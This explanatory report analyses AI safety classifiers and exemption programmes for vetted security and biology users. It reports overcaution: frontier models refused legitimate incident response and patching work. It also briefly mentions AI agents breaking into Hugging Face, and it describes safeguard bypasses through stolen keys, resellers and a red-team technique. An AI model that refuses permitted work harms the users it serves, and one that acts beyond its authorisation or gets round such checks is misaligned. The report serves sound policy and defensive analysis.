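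In production the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. With a first stage that costs almost nothing, the formula gives

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report over the two-stage cascade.

Only the company running a model can read its activations, so a developer who calls the model through a provider's API can't add a probe. A probe may also stop working when the model changes. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted probes to small open models and then applied them to other versions of the same models.

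In three of the four model families, a probe fitted to the base version worked almost as well on the version trained to follow instructions. In the fourth, Gemma-3, it caught only 18% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 75% for a probe fitted to the instruction-trained version. A provider should therefore retest the probe after every model update and expect to refit it. Refitting can be quick, since Llorente-Saguer used only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples.

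### What the four systems cost and refused

Cunningham and colleagues compare the successive systems on cost, resistance to attack and refusals. Computing cost is relative to the previous generation of classifiers.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-teaming queries | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
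| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system (probe, then probe and classifier together) | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the old classifiers' computing, not the main model's. Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1% extra computing if the system ran on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The same classifier adds a larger percentage to a main model that uses less computing, so an operator running a lighter model than Opus 4.0 should expect more than 1%.

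The table's 0.073% refusal rate for the previous generation and the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper come from different systems. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals when classifiers for chemical weapons guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measured on the sample of 5,000 conversations. For the newer paper, Anthropic built a version of the old design that guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and covered a wider range of weapons. Anthropic set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and it refused 0.073% in its first week on production traffic.

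The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but measured against the 0.073% in its own table, the drop is 32%. The final system also refuses more than the two-stage cascade before it (0.050% against 0.036%), so although the probe saved a great deal of computing power, there is no sign that it reduced wrongful blocks.

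Even these comparisons are rough. The 0.050% comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without acting on the scores. The other systems guarded different models at different times.

The evidence that the final system resists attacks better than the cascade is weak too. Its rate of 0.00505 per thousand queries comes from a single vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.028, which covers every other rate in the table. The data better support the conclusion that Anthropic cut the computing cost of the exchange classifier by a factor of about 40 without any visible loss of protection, which is still a very good result.

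The conference abstract by Cunningham and colleagues presents the two-stage cascade as the production system and reports a 5.4-fold saving and a 0.036% refusal rate for it.

### Why most blocks are wrong when misuse is rare

Even at a refusal rate as low as 0.05%, the chance that a given block is correct depends on how common misuse is.

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 0.05% of harmless ones. Out of 100 million requests, 1,000 are harmful and the classifier flags 950 of them. It also flags about 50,000 of the harmless requests. The share of flags that are right is

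950 ÷ (950 + 50,000) = 1.9%

About 98% of the blocked requests are therefore legitimate, even though the classifier wrongly blocks only one harmless request in 2,000. The misuse rate of one in 100,000 is an assumption, since nobody outside the providers knows the true rate, but a much higher rate would be surprising for something as rare as serious weapons work. The table below varies the false-positive rate and keeps the other assumptions the same.

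| False-positive rate | Harmless requests flagged, per 100 million | Harmful requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 950 | 0.1% |
| 0.38% | 380,000 | 950 | 0.25% |
| 0.05% | 50,000 | 950 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 950 | 49% |

Researchers often report how many attacks a classifier catches at a 1% false-positive rate. On these assumptions, only about one flag in a thousand would be right at that rate. Even then, many classifiers are poor at catching attacks. Llorente-Saguer tested ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters. It had a 94% chance of scoring a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, but it caught only 30% of harmful prompts when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless ones.

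Measuring a false-positive rate as low as 0.05% takes many harmless requests. Llorente-Saguer's evaluation used 750 harmless prompts, and a classifier with that rate would probably flag none of them. An operator would need about 40,000 harmless requests to expect 20 false alarms, so a vendor's claim of a very low rate is of little use unless the vendor also reports the size of the test.

A cascade makes the second classifier's task somewhat easier. If the probe sends 5.5% of traffic to it, including nearly all the harmful requests, the harmful share rises from one in 100,000 to roughly one in 5,500. Misuse is still rare in that traffic, and most of the final flags will be wrong.

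A single flag is therefore poor evidence against a user. It can justify withholding one answer if a wrong block does little harm and a missed attack could do much more. Suspending accounts after one flag would mostly punish innocent people. Repeated flags are better evidence, but only if the user's ordinary work doesn't explain them.

### How false positives accumulate over a long job

A person who gets a wrongful refusal in a chat can rephrase the question. An agent may simply stop, and a long job gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake. If each call has a probability f of a wrongful block and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one block in n calls is

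1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each call has a 0.38% chance of being wrongly blocked, a job of 200 calls has a 53% chance of at least one block. At 0.05% per call, that chance falls to 9.5%. An agent that fails on half its long jobs is barely usable, but if it fails on one in ten, retries and fallback models can probably compensate.

The 53% is more an illustration than an estimate, because Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38% per conversation, not per call. Calls within one job also aren't independent, because they share much of the same context. As with slow checks, fewer jobs are blocked than if calls were independent, but those jobs are blocked repeatedly.

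The average also hides large differences between users. Suppose people doing dual-use work send one in a thousand of all requests but receive half of all flags. With an overall flag rate of 0.05%, the classifier would flag a quarter of their requests and only 0.025% of everyone else's. These numbers are invented, but the 2025 classifiers did raise false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Even a user flagged on only 1% of calls would see at least one block in 87% of 200-call jobs.

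### Claude Fable 5's wide safety margin

Better classifiers don't necessarily lead to fewer blocks, because the provider also sets the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities). Anthropic says these classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%, but blocks were clearly much more common.

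Many of these blocks were deliberate because they fell within the wide safety margin that Anthropic had set for the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin also protects against jailbreaks. An attacker who disguises requests slightly better gets through only those that were probably harmless anyway, and needs a much better disguise to get dangerous help.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic considered this a minor breach because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The US government nevertheless imposed export controls on 12 June after learning of the researchers' report, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. The model returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless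 requests during routine coding and debugging.

The margin initially covered almost all of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this on the grounds that the alternative was to delay the model's release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic narrowed the classifier by rewriting its rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asking experts for comments and retraining it on new data. In Anthropic's own testing, biology requests triggered about 85% fewer interventions. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now mostly go through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked.

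Anthropic's newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests, according to its September 2026 announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*. This is partly because Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction comes from this rule change and how much from a more accurate classifier.

Anthropic also made each block less disruptive by rerouting flagged requests to a less capable model and notifying the user. The substitute was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and Claude Opus 5 by August. This design is sensible because many flags are wrong, and a student whose question about cell division is wrongly flagged will probably still get a good answer from the substitute.

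The fallback helps specialists less, because it removes the extra ability they chose Fable 5 for. Anthropic's system card for the model reports that, with the classifiers on, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, so a security tester who pays for the stronger model gets roughly the weaker one's performance on their main work.

Users also need to know when a safeguard has affected their answer, or they may blame the model or their own prompt. Anthropic at first hid the Fable 5 safeguards that cover the development of frontier language models. It later told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

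### What cheaper checks change about exemptions

When checks added 23.7% to the computing bill, a customer running a $100,000 batch job could have saved $23,700 by getting an exemption, which was a serious financial reason to ask for one. At an overhead of 1%, the exemption saves $1,000, and approving, recording and later reviewing it could easily cost more than that. For a provider with probes and a good cascade, computing cost alone is now a weak reason to leave traffic unchecked.

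The cost argument is stronger for application builders who can't read the main model's activations and have to run a separate classifier. They can still build a cascade from two such classifiers, but the first has to process all the text again. Even a provider may need more than 1% extra compute if it covers several subjects or sets cautious thresholds. If a probe escalated 30% of traffic instead of 5.5%, the cascade would use more than five times as much compute.

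The argument from false positives is harder to answer, because lowering a check's computing cost doesn't change whom it blocks. Greater accuracy doesn't solve the problem for dual-use work either. Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block even penetration testers, whom clients hire to break into their systems. A tester differs from a criminal in who they are and whose permission they have, and the text of a request doesn't reliably show either.

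Some of the boundaries also fall within a single job. Anthropic's list classes reverse-engineering malware as benign and debugging malware as prohibited. An analyst who takes apart a captured virus, finds that it crashes in the test environment and tries to get it running may cross into prohibited use.

The same problem arises in biology, because making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Even a classifier that applied Anthropic's rules perfectly would block the penetration tester and the vaccine researcher. To let them work, the provider needs information about them that isn't in their requests.

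## How providers loosen checks for vetted users

Providers get the missing information by vetting people who apply for an exemption. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programmes for cybersecurity and have made narrower arrangements for biology.

### Why blocks fall mostly on professionals

Most people never ask an AI about malware, exploits or ways past a login. Those who do are attackers and security professionals, and the professionals probably far outnumber the attackers, so most of the blocked requests are theirs. The same is probably true of virologists and toxicologists in biology. Rewording the question doesn't help much, because it is still about malware or a pathogen.

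Safeguards can block security staff while they are responding to an attack. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its staff turned to AI to investigate. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked their reverse engineering as a suspected exploit attempt. The staff used open-weight models instead, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security group Talos, reports that the switch delayed the response. He adds that Hugging Face's business is hosting such models, and that most companies couldn't have switched so quickly.

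OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent, had a similar experience in October. Its co-creator Dax Raad said attackers targeted the company's systems for 48 hours, according to an Axios report relayed by the Korean broadcaster SBS (2026). Frontier models helped investigate at first but began refusing when the investigation reached code that might be malicious. OpenCode later joined one of OpenAI's programmes for vetted defenders.

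Smaller cases of blocked security work are easy to find. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to explain how a worm steals login tokens. Claude Code refused to analyse the worm, which searches Claude Code's own files, among other places. In another complaint, ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to their own product. Claude Code found a problem that a one-line change would fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. The engineer could have applied for an exemption, but objected to waiting several business days and handing over an identity document with no guarantee of approval.

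Anthropic says nobody needs an exemption to patch known issues, so the engineer probably ran into a false positive. A more accurate classifier would fix that without requiring anyone to prove their identity. An exemption is a better remedy for people like the newsletter's author, whose requests a classifier may be flagging as its designers intended.

These are anecdotes, and people rarely post about requests that went through. However, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models in general, and OpenAI accepts that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work.

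Bianco and ./techtipsy both add that criminals don't have to apply for anything. They can run an open-weight model, if necessary one that has been "abliterated", meaning stripped of its training to refuse. This is a good argument for giving defenders access, but a weaker one for dropping the checks altogether. Defenders want an exemption, instead of using open-weight models themselves, because they expect frontier models such as Claude and GPT to be better. To the extent that they're right, blocking attackers from frontier models still achieves something.

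### From a few known institutions to an application form

When Anthropic put biological-weapons classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also offered "targeted exemptions" from some of the classifiers' actions. Only organisations that already had a relationship with Anthropic could get one. Anthropic vetted them by hand, checking that they were legitimate, protected their information and had followed its policies. It kept monitoring exempt users and reserved the right to switch the classifiers back on if it found signs of misuse or if a user went beyond the agreed purpose.

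Vetting by hand works for a few dozen laboratories, but far more people do security work, and many of them have never dealt with Anthropic. Cybersecurity classifiers therefore needed a different arrangement. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with such classifiers and gave blocked users a link to its Cyber Verification Program (CVP). The original CVP had one level of access, which loosened the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams.

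Anthropic ran a second programme alongside it, Project Glasswing, which let organisations that secure critical software use Claude Mythos, the family of models that Anthropic considers its most capable in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports roughly 50 initial partners and announces about 150 more.

Anthropic also looked for ways to help defenders without exempting them. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can prompt a model directly. The company's Claude Security product therefore runs the stronger model, Mythos 5, over a customer's code and returns a list of weaknesses with suggested fixes, but the customer cannot ask the model for an exploit.

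Providers can also loosen the checks for everybody. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it expected the model's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, SecurityWeek reported. Users could search source code for vulnerabilities, but penetration testing and exploit generation stayed blocked for anyone who hadn't joined the CVP. Changes like this mean fewer people need an exemption, which is better than vetting them.

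On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing and the original CVP into a new programme with three tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. All three tiers include Mythos models, but they differ in how far Anthropic loosens the safeguards.

### What Anthropic's three tiers allow

The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as they stood in early December 2026, with the account in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*.

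| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Security teams, critical infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters, individual researchers | Penetration-testing firms and in-house red teams; no individuals | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers; no individuals |
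| What Anthropic unblocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Also authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks and exploit development | Also authorised attacks on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques |
| What stays off limits | Offensive work | Deploying ransomware, testing high-risk safety systems | The activities banned in every tier |
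| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. A Specialized member may test whether an attacker could shut down a power station, but not actually cause a shutdown.

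An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work and confirm that they meet security requirements, which get stricter with each tier.

Red Team Access requires evidence of offensive security work. For an established testing firm, one item is enough, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one needs at least a year of registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted document from a recent job. An in-house team must show that its employer runs a serious security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

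Applicants for Specialized Access must explain which activities they can't carry out in the Red Team tier. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, since most operators need help with defence rather than permission to attack.

Anthropic warns approved members that its classifiers may still block permitted work. The exemption covers only cybersecurity, so a hospital's security team with Defense Access is still subject to the ordinary biology classifiers.

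The two-day target is much shorter than the wait the single-tier programme was known for, but it is still too slow to help a company that applies after a break-in. OpenCode's attackers were at work for 48 hours, the same length as the target. Security teams should apply before they need the exemption and test it on old cases.

### What the tiers blocked in a simulated attack

Anthropic tested the tiers with CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. Under each tier's safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 10 challenges five times each, or 50 trials per tier. Help Net Security reports the results.

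| Access | Trials with a block | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| No CVP access | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The important result is the jump between Defense and Red Team Access. Defense Access isn't meant for offensive operations, so its 46 blocks are mostly the intended outcome and its four successes are leaks. Four leaks in 50 trials is a rate of 8%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. The true uncertainty is wider because repeated attempts at the same challenge aren't independent. The model may also have done useful work for an attacker before being blocked "at some point."

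Under Red Team Access the classifiers never intervened, so they didn't cause any of the 16 unsuccessful trials. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the model's success rate with no safeguards as 67.6%, nearly the same as the 68% under Red Team Access. For operations like these, protection against a malicious Red Team member therefore depends on vetting and monitoring. The remaining blocks on ransomware and similar actions may still work, but these challenges didn't trigger them.

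The test doesn't measure how often Defense Access blocks the work it is meant to allow. To find out, Anthropic would need to run the same tier on a few hundred ordinary malware analyses and incident investigations. For most applicants, the block rate would be more useful than the benchmark score.

### OpenAI's route from rerouted accounts to Daybreak

OpenAI initially used a different penalty, which its *Cyber Safety* describes for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026. Classifiers looked for signs of suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was weaker at hacking. Users could get the newer model back by joining a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals verified their identity on a website, and companies could request access for a whole team through their OpenAI representative.

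OpenAI wanted very few users to need the programme, and it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. With an account-level check, a developer who asks one suspicious question may lose the better model for unrelated work, whereas a request-level check reroutes only that question. But an attacker can split a job into requests that each look innocent, which is easier to notice in the account's history. A provider can get most of the benefits of both by blocking individual requests while still reviewing the whole account.

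OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the programme was expanding to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Those approved for the highest tier got access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations.

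In August OpenAI reorganised its access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds models trained for vulnerability research and authorised attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how many requests for advanced cyber work models completed under each arrangement in an internal test.

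| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI says Daybreak Blue removed the system-level safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, but this raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point. The model still refused nearly everything because of its own training. For requests like these, turning off the classifier achieves very little unless the provider also supplies a model trained to accept them.

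One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts browser cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A thief would want the same program, so OpenAI is relying entirely on what it knows about the user.

The test used requests for exploit chains and ways to bypass logins. Daybreak Blue is not meant for these tasks, so the results give little evidence of how much it helps someone investigating a break-in.

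By the end of November, OpenAI had narrowed the exemptions. Approved users no longer got looser safeguards automatically, because Daybreak was off by default and they had to enable it for a request. This is sensible, since an analyst can use the looser safeguards for a malware sample and the standard ones for everything else.

The other change was that the newest models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, required Daybreak Red, though Daybreak Blue still loosened checks on GPT-6 Sol. Red had been open to approved individuals in August but now accepted applications only from organisations. GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, needed a separate approval even within Red. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some security researchers complained that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers with unrestricted open-weight models.

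OpenAI is more cautious about biology. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety, security and intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the safeguards still block anything associated with weapons. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

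Microsoft's and Google's arrangements are only partly comparable. Microsoft lets approved customers switch off content filters, but this matters more to a firm that moderates abusive posts than to one that analyses malware. Google keeps its built-in protections on for everyone. Both companies also sell Claude through their cloud services, but Anthropic vets those customers itself. They link their Google or Microsoft cloud account to Anthropic's verification portal and apply for the same CVP tiers.

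### When an exemption is worth its risk

An exemption is worthwhile if the wrongful blocks it removes would have cost more than the attacks it lets through. Per request, the condition is

false-block rate × cost per block > malicious rate × detection rate × harm

The false-block rate is the share of the group's requests that the classifier wrongly blocks, and the malicious rate is the share that are attacks. The formula includes the detection rate because an attack the classifier would have missed does the same harm with or without the exemption.

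Take a security team with some purely illustrative figures. The classifier wrongly blocks 5% of its requests, and each block wastes $5 of an analyst's time:

0.05 × $5 = $0.25 per request

One request in 10 million is malicious, the classifier would catch 95% of those, and each one that gets through does $1 million of harm:

0.0000001 × 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $0.095 per request

The exemption saves more than the harm it is expected to cause, so the provider should grant it. If one request in a million is malicious, the expected harm rises to $0.95, which is more than the savings, and the classifier should stay on. The savings equal the expected harm when about one request in 3.8 million is malicious.

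These rates are easier to judge per person. If each team member makes 10,000 requests a year, wrongful blocks cost $2,500 per person per year. If one person in 1,000 uses the exemption for a $1 million attack each year, or loses the account to someone who does, the expected harm is $950 per person. The break-even point is one person in 380, so on these figures a provider should grant the exemption if it expects its vetting to keep the rate below that.

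By the same rule, being trustworthy isn't enough to justify an exemption. If a classifier wrongly blocks only 0.05% of an accounting firm's requests, and each wrong block costs $5, the average cost is a quarter of a cent per request. To justify switching the classifier off, the firm's risk would have to be about one-hundredth of the security team's break-even level. Saving the classifier's computing cost adds very little to the case for an exemption if the overhead is 1%.

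Some of the inputs are much easier to estimate than others. A provider can review a sample of blocked requests to find the false-block rate, and customers can estimate how much time they lose to a block, from a few seconds of rewording to hours during a break-in.

The detection rate is less certain than it looks, because providers measure it on test attacks and real attackers adapt. It also overstates the benefit if a blocked attacker gets the same help from an open-weight model. Bianco's point about unrestricted models is therefore a reason to reduce the right-hand side of the inequality, though not to zero.

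Nobody knows what fraction of vetted users' requests are malicious. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in 3.8 million, a provider would have to review about 11 million requests and find no malicious ones. Its reviewers would also have to recognise every attack, including those that look like ordinary penetration testing.

The harm is the most uncertain input, because a few disasters could account for most of it. If a deliberately released pathogen would do $1 trillion of damage, and one in 100,000 malicious biology requests leads to a release, the average harm per malicious request is $10 million. Even if only one request in 10 million is malicious, the expected harm is $0.95 per request, nearly four times the cost of the wrongful blocks in the security example.

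The rule therefore can't determine whether to exempt a particular laboratory, but it can help a provider decide which kinds of work to unblock. Classifiers wrongly block many requests for malware analysis, and answering one usually does limited harm. Few legitimate users need to deploy ransomware, and the harm could be enormous. A provider that applies the rule to each kind of work separately will unblock malware analysis first and may never unblock ransomware. Anthropic's tiers roughly follow this pattern, as does OpenAI's life-science programme, which loosens limits on dual-use answers but keeps the blocks on weapons.

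### Who gets left out

Vetting favours people who work for an institution with good paperwork. Anthropic's 2025 exemptions required an established relationship, and biologists who want to join OpenAI's life-science programme have to ask their institution's OpenAI account representative for an application. In the CVP, a testing firm can use one recent CVE credit to support an application for Red Team Access, but an independent researcher can't apply even with 20.

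The October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons an organisation might not get access, including the legal environment it operates in and the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over that access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they could exclude a competent security team because of its country's laws, which it can't change.

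The providers' best reply is that individuals can get access too. Anyone doing real security work can apply for Defense Access with a paid Claude plan and a photo ID, and adults can apply to OpenAI for Daybreak Blue. This largely answers the objection for malware analysis and incident response, although some people will have good reasons not to give an AI company their ID.

It doesn't answer the objection for offensive research, which independent researchers also do. They routinely write exploits to prove that a vulnerability is real. Defense Access covers validating vulnerabilities but not developing exploits, so these researchers will probably run into this limit often. At OpenAI, they also can't get looser safeguards on the GPT-6.2 models.

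Providers have some good reasons to require that users belong to an organisation. An employer can authorise a test in writing, check its testers' backgrounds and control their computers. The break-even rule supports these requirements if they reduce the malicious rate, but it doesn't support favouring organisations for size or prestige alone. Any member of a team of 75 could misuse the exemption, and neither provider's programme page includes evidence that large organisations misuse it less often than individuals with a long public record.

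Products with fixed outputs help some of the people that vetting leaves out. A small software company that could never pass a Red Team review can still have Mythos 5 scan its code if it pays for an Enterprise plan. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. But a researcher with an unusual idea needs to direct the model, and a scanner is a poor substitute for that.

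The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, has proposed managed access to AI tools for biology, which means matching the checks on users to the risk of what they want to use. Done well, this is fairer than the same check for every tool, because a student could use low-risk tools freely and only the most dangerous capabilities would require institutional checks. But if each provider relies on its own sales contacts to decide who passes, a virologist at a small university with a legitimate project and a safe laboratory may have nobody to ask for access.

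A provider could reduce the unfairness at fairly little expense by letting individuals with a verifiable record of reporting vulnerabilities apply for limited access to do offensive security work, perhaps restricted to open-source code on an isolated machine. It could also publish how many applicants it rejects, by type and country, so outsiders could see whether the rules exclude risky applicants or mainly those without institutional backing.

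## Why a trusted account can carry an untrusted request

A provider vets a person or an organisation, then exempts their account. From then on, its software checks only the login or key and loosens the classifier for any request that arrives with it, even though the danger lies in the individual requests.

A thief may be using the account's API key. The person the provider vetted may have changed their plans or lent the account to a friend. A company may be passing on requests from its own customers, whom the provider has never checked. Or an honest employee may have asked an AI assistant to read an email that a stranger wrote to manipulate it.

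The malicious rate in the break-even rule has to include all of these. Suppose only one approved person in 10,000 is dishonest, but thieves take over one account in 200 each year and use each for an attack of the size assumed earlier. The true rate is then about one in 200, nearly twice the break-even rate of one in 380.

### Stolen keys and hijacked logins

An API key is a string of characters that an application sends with each request so that the provider knows which customer to bill. Anyone who copies the key can send requests as that customer. Developers often leave keys in public code or mobile apps by mistake, where strangers find them.

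In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the group responsible, Storm-2139. Its members collected exposed credentials from public sources, used them to enter customers' accounts, changed what the AI services would do and resold the access. Some members wrote the tools and others sold them, often at several price levels. The buyers made nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

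Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. Two months later it named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In an email to Microsoft's lawyers, someone accusing the operators of one proxy alleged that it had more than 3,500 users.

Microsoft doesn't say that any of the stolen keys came from a customer approved to turn off content filters. The group had to work to get past the safeguards. A thief with an exempt customer's key could skip much of that work.

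The search for keys has since become more organised. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys left in the code. Criminals in the same network test what they find and grade it for resale. They can sell a stolen AI key or use it to get computing power at someone else's expense. Using the key also helps hide them, because their activity is logged under the owner's account.

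An attacker with a stolen key is harder to notice if the key belongs to an exempt account. If requests for exploits start coming from a bakery's account, the provider has an obvious reason to investigate, but a penetration tester may send such requests every day. Even with ordinary keys, one hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks, switching between stolen keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. The attacker got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

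Providers have responded by making credentials expire sooner. Organisations that join Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program must confirm that they replace API keys at least every seven days. Most keys that a criminal finds in an old app would already have expired. A key stolen while in use would work for at most a week, whereas the attackers in one of Anthropic's cases used a stolen key for roughly three weeks.

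A week still gives an attacker plenty of time. In another of those cases, an intruder went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Expiry also offers little protection against malware on the user's computer. Anthropic found criminals distributing fake copies of AI tools, including Claude Code, that sent the victim's keys and login sessions to the attacker. If the victim reset them, the malware sent the new ones too.

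Anthropic is therefore phasing out API keys for exempt traffic. In its developer console, members of the Red Team and Specialized tiers must already turn these keys off, and Defense Access will stop accepting them on 15 December 2026. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation instead. With this method, a program proves its identity through the cloud system it runs on and receives a short-lived credential, so developers have no permanent key to leave in an app.

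People also need logins that resist phishing. A code sent by text message doesn't protect against a fake login page, because the victim types the code into the page and the attacker immediately uses it on the real site. A passkey works only with the real site. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members of OpenAI's cyber programme would need a passkey stored on a physical device from 1 September 2026, and those without one would return to standard access. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins in its upper two tiers and extends the rule to Defense Access on 15 December.

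A passkey protects only the login. Malware can still steal the session afterwards, so the computer's security matters too. Anthropic's Red Team members must work on devices their organisation controls and restrict outgoing network connections, and Specialized members must also have malware protection. Anthropic's console can enforce some settings, such as key expiry, but applicants vouch for most of these controls themselves, so a careless firm can promise controls it doesn't maintain.

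### Vetted people who misuse or lend their access

More secure logins don't help if the vetted person is the one misusing the exemption. Anthropic's threat report describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons, but these aren't clear examples of such misuse because Anthropic mentions no exemption in any of them. The users had got round its restrictions on where it offers Claude, some through unauthorised resellers, and people who are hiding their location have little reason to apply for vetting.

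Over several weeks, one researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so all the exchanges took place on the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the researcher got limited help, mostly with clerical parts of data analysis and study design. In two other cases, on venoms and toxins, the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, but these researchers were studying new compounds that might become painkillers or poisons.

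Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm. It concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer advanced help with biology. However, an identity check would have helped little in these cases, because it would have confirmed that they were real scientists.

It is harder to tell what their institutions intend. One grant application, for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily, worried Anthropic partly because a military institute would carry out the research. Scientists may not know their own institution's aims. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A researcher in that position could fill in an exemption application honestly and still be helping to build a weapon.

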